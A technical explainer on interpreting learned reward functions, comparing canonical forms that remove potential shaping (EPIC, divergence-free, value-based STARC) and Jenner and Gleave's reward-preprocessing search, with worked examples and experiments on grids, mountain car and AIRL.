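Gleave and colleagues prove that the shaping cancels whatever weights the user chooses, but the weights still determine where the reward appears. If all the weight is on G, the move from B to G gets 0 and the moves from A to B and from G to B get 0.9 each, so the reward appears one step earlier. If all the weight is on A, the formula happens to return the original table, with its single 1, because the original reward gives nothing for moving to A. These are extreme choices, but they show that one shouldn't read much into the exact position of a reward in a canonical plot.

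The weights also control how far an error spreads. Suppose a reward network is wrong by $\lambda$ on a single transition, from state $x$ by action $u$ to state $x'$. Gleave and colleagues show that the shaping applied by the formula then changes by at most

$$\lambda\,\big(1 + \gamma\,p(x)\big)\,q(u)\,p(x'),$$

for positive $\lambda$, where $p$ and $q$ are the weights of the states and actions. In the three-state example, where the reward depends only on the two states, an error of 1 in one cell can shift other cells by up to 0.433. With a thousand equally weighted states the shift would be about 0.001. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the weight widely.

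Broad weights also have a drawback. The formula draws $S'$ without regard to the environment, so it evaluates the network on transitions that can't happen, such as a jump across a grid. Gleave and colleagues include these transitions deliberately because they may become possible in another environment. Jenner and colleagues object that including them can make similar rewards look far apart. Two later variants, DARD and SRRD, change which transitions enter the averages.

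### What a wrong discount factor leaves behind

The cancellation also needs the right discount factor. Suppose the shaping used $\gamma$ and the person canonicalizing the reward uses $g$. Repeating the sum with $g$ in the formula leaves

$$(\gamma - g)\big(\Phi(s') - \bar\Phi\big).$$

This remainder depends only on the next state, so it is a bonus for being in a state with high potential, or a penalty if $g$ is too large. An agent can collect this bonus repeatedly, which potential shaping prevents.

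With $g = 0.99$ in place of 0.9, every move into A in the shaped three-state table is still 0.45 too high, and every move into G is 0.45 too low. The move from B to G falls to 0.107. The largest entries are now 0.34, for staying in A and for moving from G to A, so an agent trained on this table would go to A and stay there. The discount factor was off by only 0.09, but the potentials ranged from 0 to 10, and a small error in $g$ is harmless only if the potential varies little.

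In AIRL, the discount factor is a setting chosen before training. A reward network fitted to preferences may have no such setting. Christiano and colleagues' model adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, while the agent later trained on those rewards usually discounts them. If the judges' choices contain shaping, there is no record of which $\gamma$ it follows. One precaution is to canonicalize with several values of $g$ and see whether the plot changes much.

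### The smallest equivalent reward

Jenner and colleagues use the analogy with vector calculus again for their canonical form. They give each possible transition a positive weight $w$ and define the divergence of a reward at a state as the weighted total of the rewards for leaving that state, minus $\gamma$ times the weighted total of the rewards for entering it. (They also divide by a weight for the state, which doesn't affect the final result.) Their canonical form is the equivalent reward whose divergence is zero at every state.

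They prove that any reward splits in exactly one way into two parts,

$$R = R_0 + \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big],$$

where $R_0$ has zero divergence. To find $\Phi$, take the divergence of both sides. $R_0$ drops out, which leaves an equation with the divergence of a shaping term on one side and the divergence of $R$ on the other:

$$\Delta\Phi = \operatorname{div} R.$$

The operator $\Delta$ is a discounted version of the Laplacian from physics. On a finite set of states, the equation is a system of linear equations, one per state. It has a unique solution if $\gamma$ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop. Without these conditions, $\Phi$ may not be unique, but $R_0$ still is.

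For the original three-state table with equal weights, the divergences at A, B and G are 0, 1 and −0.9. The equation for each state $s$ is

$$1.8\,\big[\Phi(A)+\Phi(B)+\Phi(G)\big] - 5.43\,\Phi(s) = \operatorname{div} R(s),$$

and the solution is about −1.10, −1.29 and −0.94. Subtracting the shaping term for these potentials gives the canonical form.

**Divergence-free form of both tables**

| From | to A | to B | to G |
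|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.110 | 0.055 | −0.260 |
| B | −0.295 | −0.129 | 0.556 |
| G | 0.055 | 0.221 | −0.094 |

The outgoing rewards in row B add up to 0.133. The rewards for entering B add up to 0.147, or 0.133 after discounting.

The two parts of the split are orthogonal (the weighted sum of their products is zero), so by Pythagoras, adding any shaping to $R_0$ can only increase the weighted sum of squares. $R_0$ is therefore the smallest equivalent reward by this measure. Fitting a shaping term to the reward by least squares and subtracting it gives $R_0$. The squares add up to 282.75 in the shaped table, 1 in the original, 0.647 in the EPIC form and 0.556 in $R_0$.

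So the table with a single 1 does not have the smallest sum of squares. Squaring penalizes one large number more than many small ones, so the least-squares solution spreads the reward over all nine cells. This doesn't help a person who wants to see what the agent is rewarded for, so searches for a sparse equivalent reward replace the square with a measure that favours zeros.

Unlike EPIC, the method uses only transitions listed as possible, so a network's arbitrary outputs on other transitions can't affect the result. The amount of computation depends on the size of the environment. When the state is a camera image, there are too many states to write an equation for each, and the obvious substitute is a second neural network that represents the potential. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tried a related method as an alternative to EPIC, training a potential network to bring one reward as close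 as possible to another. For a simple task with a point moving along a line, the comparison took 31 hours, against less than two for EPIC. It also put two equivalent rewards 0.58 apart when the correct distance was zero. This was one early implementation, and minimizing a reward's own size may be easier than matching it to another, but the result shows that an exact theorem about the best potential doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

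### Subtracting the value of a policy

The third form comes from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on a family of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison. Pick any policy $\pi$ and keep it fixed. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and receives the reward $R$. The value-based form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

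where $S'$ now follows the real dynamics for state $s$ and action $a$.

Shaping with $\Phi$ lowers every policy's return from state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The term $-V^\pi(s)$ therefore rises by $\Phi(s)$ and $\gamma V^\pi(S')$ falls by $\gamma\Phi(S')$, which cancels the shaping in $R$. In the standard form, the average reward for the next step under $\pi$ is zero from every state.

What the result looks like depends heavily on $\pi$. In the three-state example, three policies give three quite different tables:

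- If $\pi$ always stays put, its value under the original reward is 0 everywhere, and the formula returns the original table from either input.
- If $\pi$ moves at random, the values of A, B and G are 1, 1.33 and 1, and the result is the EPIC table above.
- If $\pi$ happens to be the optimal policy, the result is the advantage table that AIRL tends to learn.

EPIC matches the value-based form because, for $\gamma$ below 1, its formula adds exactly the shaping given by the value function of an imaginary agent that acts at random and lands in a random state after every step. Skalse and colleagues point out that $V^\pi$ can come from a very different environment from the one where the agent trains. Choosing the weights in EPIC, like choosing the policy in the value-based form, therefore means choosing which agent's expected return to subtract.

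The one real difference is the average over $S'$, which removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. For example, the leap from A has redistributed rewards of −1 for landing in B and 4 for landing in G. The value-based form with the stay-put policy replaces both with their probability-weighted average, 0, so the misleading penalty and bonus disappear from the plot.

If a reward really did distinguish between landing in B and landing in G, averaging would remove that distinction too, and the averaged reward would be wrong as soon as the odds of landing in each state changed. Leaving out the average and using $R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ keeps the distinction and removes only shaping. The STARC experiments include this version as VALPotential.

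### Is EPIC safe as a distance?

The second half of EPIC compares two canonical forms. It computes the correlation $\rho$ between their values over a coverage distribution of transitions, then converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

Skalse and colleagues ask what a small distance guarantees. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under two rewards. They call a distance $d$ *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the second reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

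$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the loss, measured by the first reward, from choosing a policy according to the second. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under the first reward, so soundness means that a small distance limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. The STARC paper proves that all STARC distances are sound and that no EPIC-like distance is. A distance is EPIC-like if it is built the same way as EPIC on a linear canonical form that removes only shaping. A distance built on the divergence-free form is unsound for the same reason.

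The proof constructs two rewards that have a small EPIC distance even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. It starts with a reward and its negative and shrinks both, which changes neither the best policies nor the loss as a share of the gap. It then adds the same large S'-redistribution term to both. No policy's return changes, so the best policy for one reward is still the worst for the other. But their canonical forms now consist almost entirely of the shared term, so their correlation approaches 1. If the shared term is a hundred times as large as the shrunken reward and uncorrelated with it, the EPIC distance is about 0.01.

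Gleave and colleagues had proved a guarantee for EPIC, which seems to contradict this. Their bound on the loss is

$$16\,K\,\|R_1\|_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution covers what the two optimal policies do. Both theorems are correct. The factor $\|R_1\|_2$ is the overall size of the reward, including the redistribution term, and in the constructed pair it is enormous compared with what any policy can gain or lose. The bound holds but says nothing useful.

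One argument for EPIC is that S'-redistribution is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. EPIC's canonical form doesn't use the dynamics, and Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would stay meaningful in unseen environments. In such an environment, a redistribution term that two networks share may become a real reward, and the networks may then really agree about most of what matters. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can use the dynamics of whichever environment is of interest, and that the value-based form needs only samples from it. This is convincing if that environment exists and can be run, but it doesn't help someone who is inspecting a reward network precisely because they don't know where the agent will end up.

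This defence does not cover another of their examples. One reward function gives 1 if a certain action, taken in a certain state, leaves the agent there, 0.1 if it moves the agent to a second state, and zero for everything else. The other swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Both favour using that action in that state, so they rank all policies alike under any dynamics, yet EPIC puts them a positive distance apart. This error is a false alarm, which is less dangerous than the false reassurance in the soundness proof. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that a large distance cannot guarantee a large loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good however much the rewards differ.

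To test EPIC on rewards that weren't designed to fool it, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Replacing EPIC's standard form with the value-based one raised the correlation to 0.856, or 0.873 when they measured size by absolute values instead of squares. The test favors the value-based form, because that form used the dynamics of the same environment in which they measured the loss. VALPotential, which leaves S'-redistribution in place, could do about as well if the comparison weighted transitions by their probability. Perhaps much of the gain comes from ignoring transitions that never happen.

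This objection concerns the distance EPIC computes between two rewards. EPIC's formula still works for removing shaping before plotting, but the most striking feature of the plot may be a redistribution term that has no effect on the agent.

### Choosing between the forms

| | EPIC form | Divergence-free form | Value-based form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the input only by shaping? | Yes if γ < 1; at γ = 1 it also subtracts a constant | Yes | No, it also averages over next states |
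| What the user must know | γ, and how to query the reward on any transition | γ, and which transitions are possible | γ, and how to sample from the environment |
| Main cost | Averages over sampled states and actions | One linear equation per state | Learning the value of a policy |
| What the user must choose | Weights for states and actions | Weights for transitions | A policy |

The constant in the first row matters in undiscounted tasks where episodes can end early. In these tasks, subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step gives the agent a reason to finish earlier or later than it should.

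EPIC is the easiest to run on a large network, since it needs no training. For 25 comparisons on the point-moving task, Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions with 32,768 samples for each average, about a billion queries per run, which took just under two hours. A rougher version with 4,096 of each took 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours. A plot shows far fewer transitions, so it takes even less computation. Their approximation drops the last term of the formula, because a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Anyone reusing it for plots would need to restore that term, because without it the two three-state tables would differ by 0.45 in every cell.

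The value-based form is harder to estimate. For environments too large to solve exactly, Skalse and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict $V^\pi$, and any error in its predictions acts as new shaping. When they tested the form on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it came out at about 0.90 instead of 0. The distance between the reward and its exact negative was 1.71. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. The test rewards were still ranked as expected, which may be enough for deciding which of two networks is closer to a known reward, but someone reading a heatmap needs the individual values to be right.

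## Tests where the unshaped reward is known in advance

The EPIC form and the divergence-free form both spread the single 1 of the three-state example over all nine cells, which makes them hard to read. Jenner and Gleave first presented a different approach, *reward preprocessing*, at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2021. It searches through all the equivalent rewards for the one that is easiest to read, and a person then plots that one. To test it, they added shaping to simple rewards and checked whether the search recovered the original rewards.

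### How the search works

Before the search begins, anyone using the method has to choose which rewards count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave treat two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by potential shaping. If the reward will only train agents in one environment with fixed dynamics, one could also allow S'-redistribution. Jenner and Gleave leave out positive rescaling because a plot can show rewards of any size. Allowing it could also let a search for small rewards succeed by shrinking every number towards zero.

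The second choice is a cost $J$, a number that is low when a reward is easy to read. The search then looks for the potential that makes the cost as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta J(R + F_\theta).$$

$F_\theta$ is the shaping term that comes from a potential $\Phi_\theta$, which is defined by the adjustable numbers $\theta$. On a small grid, $\theta$ contains one number for each state. In larger environments, $\Phi_\theta$ is a neural network and $\theta$ is its weights. Gradient descent starts from some potential. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each number would change the cost, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it.

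The method treats the reward $R$ as a black box and needs only its output on the transitions the method uses, so $R$ can come from demonstrations, preferences or a hand-written program. The cost function has to be differentiable, but $R$ doesn't, because the search never changes $R$.

Stopping the search too early is also fairly harmless. As long as terminal states keep a potential of zero, every potential gives an equivalent reward, so a bad potential makes the plot harder to read but doesn't change the task it describes. One could instead fit a simpler model to the reward network's outputs and read that, but Jenner and Gleave point out that the simpler model will usually not be equivalent to the network, so a reader may inspect a different task.

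### Two ways to define readable

One kind of readable reward is zero almost everywhere, so that the reader only has to look at a few transitions. Counting the non-zero rewards would measure this directly, but the count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Noise in a learned reward also means that hardly any value is exactly zero. Jenner and Gleave therefore use

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(R(s,a,s'))\big],$$

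where $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$ and the average is over the coverage distribution. The logarithm favours concentrating the reward in fewer places. A single reward of 2 and two rewards of 1 have the same total under $|x|$, but under the logarithm the single 2 costs 1.10 and the two 1s cost 1.39.

Another kind of readable reward changes slowly over time, so the reader can follow a trend instead of checking every step. The smoothness cost compares the reward $r_t$ at each step of a trajectory with the reward $r_{t+1}$ at the next step, with the same two options for $f$:

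$$J_{\text{smooth}}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\big].$$

Neither cost covers everything that makes a reward readable. A reward with one value in the left half of a room and another in the right half is easy to understand, even if neither value is zero. Jenner and Gleave describe each cost as a sufficient but not necessary condition for readability. They suggest running the search once per cost and giving the reader all the results, lowest cost first if the costs are on comparable scales. The right cost also depends on the kind of plot. For a saliency map, which shows how strongly each input affects the reward, it might be better for the reward to depend on few inputs than for most of its values to be zero.

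### The three-state example

The table below gives the sparsity cost, summed over the nine transitions, of five equivalent versions of the three-state reward. AIRL tends to learn the advantage form.

| Version | Sum of $\lvert x\rvert$ | Sum of $\log(1+\lvert x\rvert)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 40.5 | 12.96 |
| Advantage | 3.42 | 2.67 |
| EPIC form | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Divergence-free form | 1.78 | 1.55 |
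| Original | 1 | 0.69 |

The original is the cheapest of the five by either measure. It is also the cheapest of *all* equivalent rewards, which takes only a few lines to prove. Compare two ways of getting from B to A in two steps: through G, or straight to A followed by a step of waiting. These routes form a diamond, so every equivalent reward $R'$ has the same curl on them as the original:

$$\big[R'(B,G) + 0.9\,R'(G,A)\big] - \big[R'(B,A) + 0.9\,R'(A,A)\big] = 1.$$

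By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts. So

$$1 \le |R'(B,G)| + 0.9\,|R'(G,A)| + |R'(B,A)| + 0.9\,|R'(A,A)|,$$

and the right-hand side can't exceed the sum of all nine absolute values. No potential can bring the total below 1.

Only the original reward function reaches a total of 1. At that total, the two rewards with a factor of 0.9 must be zero, and so must the five that don't appear in the inequality. Relative to the original, waiting in A has a reward of $-0.1\,\Phi(A)$, so $\Phi(A)$ is zero. Moving from G to A then has a reward of $-\Phi(G)$, so $\Phi(G)$ is zero, and the move from A to B likewise shows that $\Phi(B)$ is zero.

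The original reward also minimizes the logarithmic cost. This cost is a sum of logarithms, so it equals the logarithm of the product of all the terms $1+|x|$. Multiplied out, that product is at least 1 plus the sum of the absolute values. Since that sum is at least 1, the logarithmic cost is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the original reward attains this value.

The search doesn't always return the reward a person would have written. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in G, including staying there, the absolute values sum to 3. With potentials of 5.26 for A and B and 4.74 for G, the equivalent reward is −0.53 for each of the four transitions that don't involve G, 0 for moving into or out of G, and 0.53 for staying in G. The $|x|$ cost of this reward is lower, at 2.63, even though five of its values are non-zero instead of three. A reader would see no reward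 for arriving in G. The logarithmic cost is lower for the original, but only slightly, at 2.08 compared with 2.11. The $|x|$ cost is less likely to cause this problem in a larger environment, because lowering a few large rewards in this way would put small penalties on hundreds of transitions that had none.

The example also shows that the search is slow to remove a potential shared by all the states. Starting from the shaped table, gradient descent on the sum of absolute values first lowers the potential of G and raises that of A by nearly the same amount, while B hardly moves. Once all three potentials are about 5, the total has fallen from 40.5 to 4.5, and the table contains eight entries of −0.5 and a 0.5 for moving from B to G. To remove the remaining −0.5s, the search has to lower all the potentials together, and each unit of that changes every reward by only 0.1. With a discount factor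 of 0.99, each unit would change the rewards by 0.01, so the search would have to move all the potentials by 100 to shift the rewards by 1. A search that hasn't finished is therefore likely to return rewards that differ from one another by the right amounts but are all off by the same constant.

### Ten-by-ten grids with added shaping

Jenner and Gleave ran their first tests on a ten-by-ten grid. The potential had a separate number for each square, and the cost function weighted all possible transitions equally. In the Goal task, the reward is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. In the Path task, the reward favours a particular diagonal route to the goal.

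Jenner and Gleave shaped both rewards with three potentials. The first was the Manhattan distance from the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to it. Every move changes this distance by exactly one, so the shaping adds a bonus or a penalty to every move. The second potential was the negative of this distance, which swaps the bonuses and penalties. One of these potentials therefore makes the reward seem to favour moving towards the goal and the other makes it seem to favour moving away, although the optimal policies are the same. The third potential was random, and they call its heatmap "particularly confusing".

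For Goal, the search left the unshaped reward largely unchanged and brought all three shaped versions close to it. For Path, it again recovered a reward similar to the original. The plots show results with the $|x|$ version of the sparsity cost and the logarithmic version of the smoothness cost, which worked slightly better than the alternatives. With the logarithmic sparsity cost, for example, the recovered Path reward was a little less symmetric.

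The random potential is the strongest of these tests because its values have no pattern. Manhattan distance is so regular that a person might notice the pattern and subtract it by eye, or a search might succeed only because it is biased toward regular potentials. The search used a separate number for each square, so it had no built-in bias toward any particular potential.

Path is a useful test because its reward isn't sparse. In the Goal test, the known reward was zero almost everywhere, and one of the cost functions favors such rewards, so it suited the answer unusually well. The Path reward has a fairly high cost under $|x|$, but the search still recovered something like it because the shaped versions had much higher costs. This suggests that the cost function doesn't have to match the true reward exactly, although Path is still much tidier than most rewards a person might care about.

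Jenner and Gleave judged all these results by looking at the heatmaps. They reported no measure of how close a recovered reward was to the original, and nobody unfamiliar with the original tried to read the plots. The tests are good evidence that the search can remove shaping on a grid of this size, but weaker evidence that it helps a reader, since someone who has seen the original will recognise an imperfect copy more easily than someone who hasn't.

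Jenner and Gleave added the shaping themselves, so they knew that a simple equivalent reward existed. A trained reward network may have no simple equivalent, because its errors needn't take the form of shaping. The grid tests can't show how often that happens, but they do help people interpret messy results on trained networks. If the search reliably finds a simple reward when there is one, a messy result is more likely to come from the network than from the search.

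### Mountain car

For mountain car, Jenner and Gleave compared the reward curves from expert driving before and after preprocessing. They added three shaping terms to the true reward. Two came from linear potentials, which are weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state, and the third was more complex.

For the two linear potentials, the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward curve exactly, apart from a constant shift. For the third potential, they made the curve much simpler but did not recover the original. The $|x|$ costs did about as well on the linear potentials and seemed to do worse on the third.

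When the discount factor is below 1, a constant shift is potential shaping, so the search can add one. The shift doesn't affect the smoothness cost, which depends only on differences between consecutive rewards. Only the shape of a recovered curve is therefore meaningful, and a reader can't tell from its height whether the reward for an ordinary step is slightly positive or slightly negative.

The tests with linear shaping may have been easier than they look. Jenner and Gleave generally used small neural networks for the potentials in mountain car, but switched to a linear potential in some cases where that was enough to find a simple reward. If those cases included the two linear shapings, the search covered only a small family of potentials that was certain to contain the right one, which someone inspecting a learned reward can't count on.

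A more flexible potential creates its own problem, because the costs in mountain car covered only the plotted transitions. In the three-state example, an expert starting in A makes only three different transitions, and the advantage form gives each a reward of exactly 0. The sparsity cost on the expert's transitions is then zero, the lowest possible, but the plot is a flat line that no longer shows the reward for reaching G.

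The smoothness cost can do the same. With a potential of 0.526 for B and 0 for the other two states, all three transitions have a reward of 0.474. The curve is smooth and gives the correct return, but nobody could tell from it that the reward originally came from arriving in G. When the cost covers all nine transitions, flattening the rewards this way no longer lowers it. For the smoothness cost with $|x|$, the changes between consecutive rewards over all 27 pairs of consecutive steps sum to 215 for the shaped table and 6 for the original.

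The same thing can happen in any deterministic environment if the coverage distribution contains only the steps of a single fixed policy. Some potential will then make every plotted reward zero, whatever the reward function is. A potential with few parameters usually can't do this, which may partly explain why the mountain car tests came out well. When the unshaped reward of a network is unknown, it is safer to compute the cost on more varied behaviour than the plot shows, for example by adding steps from an agent that acts at random.

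### Rewards that look different and rewards that are different

A method that removes shaping should make equivalent rewards match while keeping other rewards distinct. Gleave and colleagues checked both requirements with hand-written rewards when they introduced EPIC in 2020. Their simplest cases are four rewards, called Sparse, Dense, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid (this Path is not the ten-by-ten task of the same name).

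Sparse gives 1 for staying on a goal square in one corner and for each of the two moves into it, and 0 for the other 30 transitions. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) also prints the values for Dense. Staying on the goal earns 3 and staying anywhere else earns −1. The two moves into the goal earn 0, the ten other moves toward it earn −4, and the twelve moves away from it earn 2. These values fit Sparse multiplied by 4, minus 1 everywhere, plus shaping from a potential that rises by 3 with each step away from the goal. Leaving the goal therefore looks better in the Dense heatmap (2) than entering it (0).

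The 33 values in the two heatmaps have a correlation of only 0.20, which would put Sparse and Dense 0.63 apart on EPIC's scale without canonicalization. Canonicalization reduces that distance to 0. It is already proven to remove shaping, so this result mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

Path and Cliff test the second requirement. Both reward a route along the middle row to the goal, but they differ in how severely they penalize mistakes. Seven transitions, each ending in one of two squares beside the goal, have a reward of −1 in Path and −4 in Cliff. If the agent always moves as intended, the optimal policy is the same for both rewards and never enters those squares. If there is a significant risk of slipping, the best policy under Cliff is to take the top row instead, incurring a penalty of 1 to stay away from the penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards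 is 0.27.

Training an agent on each reward in a grid without slipping and watching the results would have shown no difference, so the distance of 0.27 is a success for comparing rewards directly. Its size is harder to interpret. According to Gleave, Sparse and Path are only 0.16 apart, although Path penalizes squares that Sparse treats as neutral. The distances rank pairs of rewards by similarity, but a person still has to look at the heatmaps to see that Path and Cliff differ in two dangerous squares.

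### When the search misses a known answer

The search that Gleave and colleagues tried as an alternative to EPIC looks for the equivalent of one reward, $R_A$, that comes closest to another, $R_B$. It adjusts a scale factor $e^\nu$, a constant $c$ and the weights $w$ of a potential network to minimise the average squared difference between $R_B$ and

$$e^\nu R_A(s,a,s') + c + \gamma\Phi_w(s') - \Phi_w(s).$$

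It then divides the remaining distance by the distance between $R_B$ and a reward of zero everywhere. The result should be 0 if the rewards are equivalent. It should never exceed 1, because the search can always shrink $R_A$ to almost zero.

On the three-by-three grid, where a table of potentials could replace the network, the method gave 0 for Sparse and Dense. It gave 1.02 for one other pair, slightly above the maximum, so the results were not perfect even here.

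The larger errors came in PointMass, where a point moves along a line and the goal is to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and the dense reward adds a shaping term based on the distance from the origin. Each reward comes with and without a penalty for hard acceleration, which gives two pairs of equivalent rewards. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 for both pairs. The search gave 0.04 for one pair. For the other, it gave the 0.58 mentioned earlier when it started from the dense reward, but 0.22 when it started from the sparse one.

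Gleave and colleagues ran the search three times, and the 95% confidence interval for this pair was only about 0.1 wide, so the 0.58 was not the result of a single unlucky run. Similar answers from repeated runs are therefore poor evidence that a search has found the best potential. The problem was worse with more complicated bodies. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, some distances were well above 1, the highest at 1.73.

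Gleave and colleagues also found that gradient descent was reliable only if the scale factor and the constant started close to their best values, which they estimated beforehand by least squares. The constant was redundant in principle, since a potential network can produce it, but including it made the search easier. This fits the three-state example, where the overall level of the rewards took longest to correct.

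Preprocessing relies on the same kind of search as computing a distance, but stopping the search too early does less damage in preprocessing. It makes a distance wrong, but it leaves a plotted reward that is still equivalent to the original, with some shaping that a better potential would have removed. However, a reader who doesn't know the unshaped reward can't easily tell this leftover shaping from real structure in the reward.

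One possible remedy is to apply the EPIC formula first, since it needs no training, and then start the search from its result. In the three-state example, the search would start with a total of 1.93 instead of 40.5. Jenner and Gleave don't report trying this combination.

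## Tests on reward networks trained from demonstrations and preferences

Jenner and Gleave also ran their search on trained rewards, which are not guaranteed to have a simple equivalent, and got mixed results. AIRL instead tries to separate the shaping from the reward during training, but this only works under stricter conditions than people often assume.

### Preprocessing trained rewards

Jenner and Gleave used two methods to train rewards for the Goal and Path tasks on the ten-by-ten grid. AIRL learned from an expert policy's demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues' preference method learned from a program that replaced the human judges and chose according to the true reward. The learned reward on the grid was a table with a separate number for each transition. They used neural networks, all of them small, only for mountain car. The searches used the same sparsity and smoothness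 costs as before, and they judged the resulting plots by eye.

The preference-trained grid rewards still looked very noisy after preprocessing. The goal square tended to stand out a little better than before, but neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping couldn't bring them close to it.

The mountain car results were better. Jenner and Gleave showed two networks, both trained on preferences between fragments of behaviour. For the first network, a simulated judge compared fragments by the true reward and sometimes chose the worse one, mostly when the two were close. For the second, the judge did the same with a shaped reward, using the optimal value function as the potential, to imitate people who reward progress. Preprocessing made both learned reward curves much simpler, though still somewhat noisy, and the improvement was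 largest for the network trained on the shaped judge's choices. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost, and the choice between $|x|$ and the logarithm in the costs made almost no difference.

This roughly matches the theory of fragment comparisons. Such comparisons reveal shaping, so the second network should have learned its judge's potential, which the search could then remove. The first judge's choices contained no shaping, so more of the mess in that curve must have come from elsewhere. The second network is probably the best evidence that preprocessing helps with trained rewards, but its judge applied one fixed potential to every choice, and human judges who like to see progress are unlikely to be that consistent.

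### Whether the leftover noise is a real error

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the mountain car curves probably reflects actual errors in the learned reward. They argue that the search recovered simple, noise-free curves from shaped versions of the true reward, so it should have done so here if shaping had been the only problem. They similarly conclude from the grid results that AIRL and the preference method had learned something other than a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward.

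This is very likely right for the grid. A ten-by-ten grid has 460 possible transitions (360 moves between neighbouring squares and 100 ways of staying put), but the potential has only 100 free numbers. If every entry in the reward table had an independent error of the same typical size, the best-fitting potential would remove on average 100/460, or about 22%, of the sum of squared errors. The typical error would shrink by about 12%, too little to notice in a heatmap.

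An imperfect search is also unlikely to explain the grid results. With a table of potentials, the $|x|$ objectives are convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. It can stop too early, but in the three-state example stopping early left a constant offset, which doesn't look like noise.

The mountain car argument is weaker. The search covered only the expert's plotted steps, so some potential would have flattened the whole curve, including the noise. The noise presumably stayed because the potential was a small network that couldn't fit it. The earlier successes don't rule this out, since they involved smooth potentials and the search had already fallen short on the most complex of them.

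The conclusion may still be correct, because a potential that flattened the expert's curve would only move the errors to transitions the plot doesn't show. Comparing the curl of the network with the curl of the true reward would be a firmer check, since no potential can change either. The true reward was available because the data were synthetic, so an EPIC distance would also have shown how much of the mess was error. Without a true reward, one can canonicalize several networks trained in different ways and see where they disagree. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering learned rewards like this, on the grounds that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be correct.

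The search might have found a cleaner reward if it could have made changes other than potential shaping. Jenner and Gleave consider this, but warn that the cleaner reward might then lead to a different policy in some environments. They hope that partial knowledge of the dynamics would make a larger class of changes safe. Jenner and colleagues' later theorem about graphs of possible transitions weakens that hope, since only potential shaping is safe in a grid with unknown walls. S'-redistribution wouldn't help either if each move has only one outcome, as is usual in such grids.

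A broader search could allow any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. It could then turn a badly wrong reward into a tidy one, as long as the two agreed on the best action in every state. The resulting plot would be easy to read, but it would no longer show the learned reward's errors about how bad each mistake is.

The noise on the grid most likely comes from the training data. In a table, learning about one transition doesn't affect the others, so transitions that rarely appear in the data stay close to their starting values. When an expert walks straight to the goal, this is true of most of the grid. These errors are real in the sense that an agent trained on the table would be exposed to them, but they are poor evidence for Jenner and Gleave's broader suggestion that reward learning often ends up far from what the user wanted.

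### How AIRL tries to separate the shaping

AIRL's classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. Fu and colleagues gave it the form

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $f$ is a learned score. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts $f$ so that $D$ is high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's. The second trains the agent with the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. If this succeeds completely, the agent behaves exactly like the expert, and the classifier can do no better than output 1/2 for every step. Then $e^f$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes that action. For an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, this logarithm is the advantage.

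To get a reward out of the advantage, Fu and colleagues build $f$ from two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The second and third terms are potential shaping with potential $h$. The hope is that $h$ will take up all the shaping, so that one can discard $h$ after training and keep $g$.

The formula alone doesn't bring this about. If $g$ can depend on the action as well as the state, it can learn the whole advantage while $h$ stays at zero, and the classifier does equally well. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict $g$ to the current state. Suppose that the true reward $r$ also depends only on the current state and that each action has a single outcome. The advantage is then $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the optimal value including the randomness bonus. Setting $f$ equal to it and collecting the terms gives

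$$\big[g(s) - h(s)\big] - \big[r(s) - V(s)\big] = \gamma\big[V(s') - h(s')\big].$$

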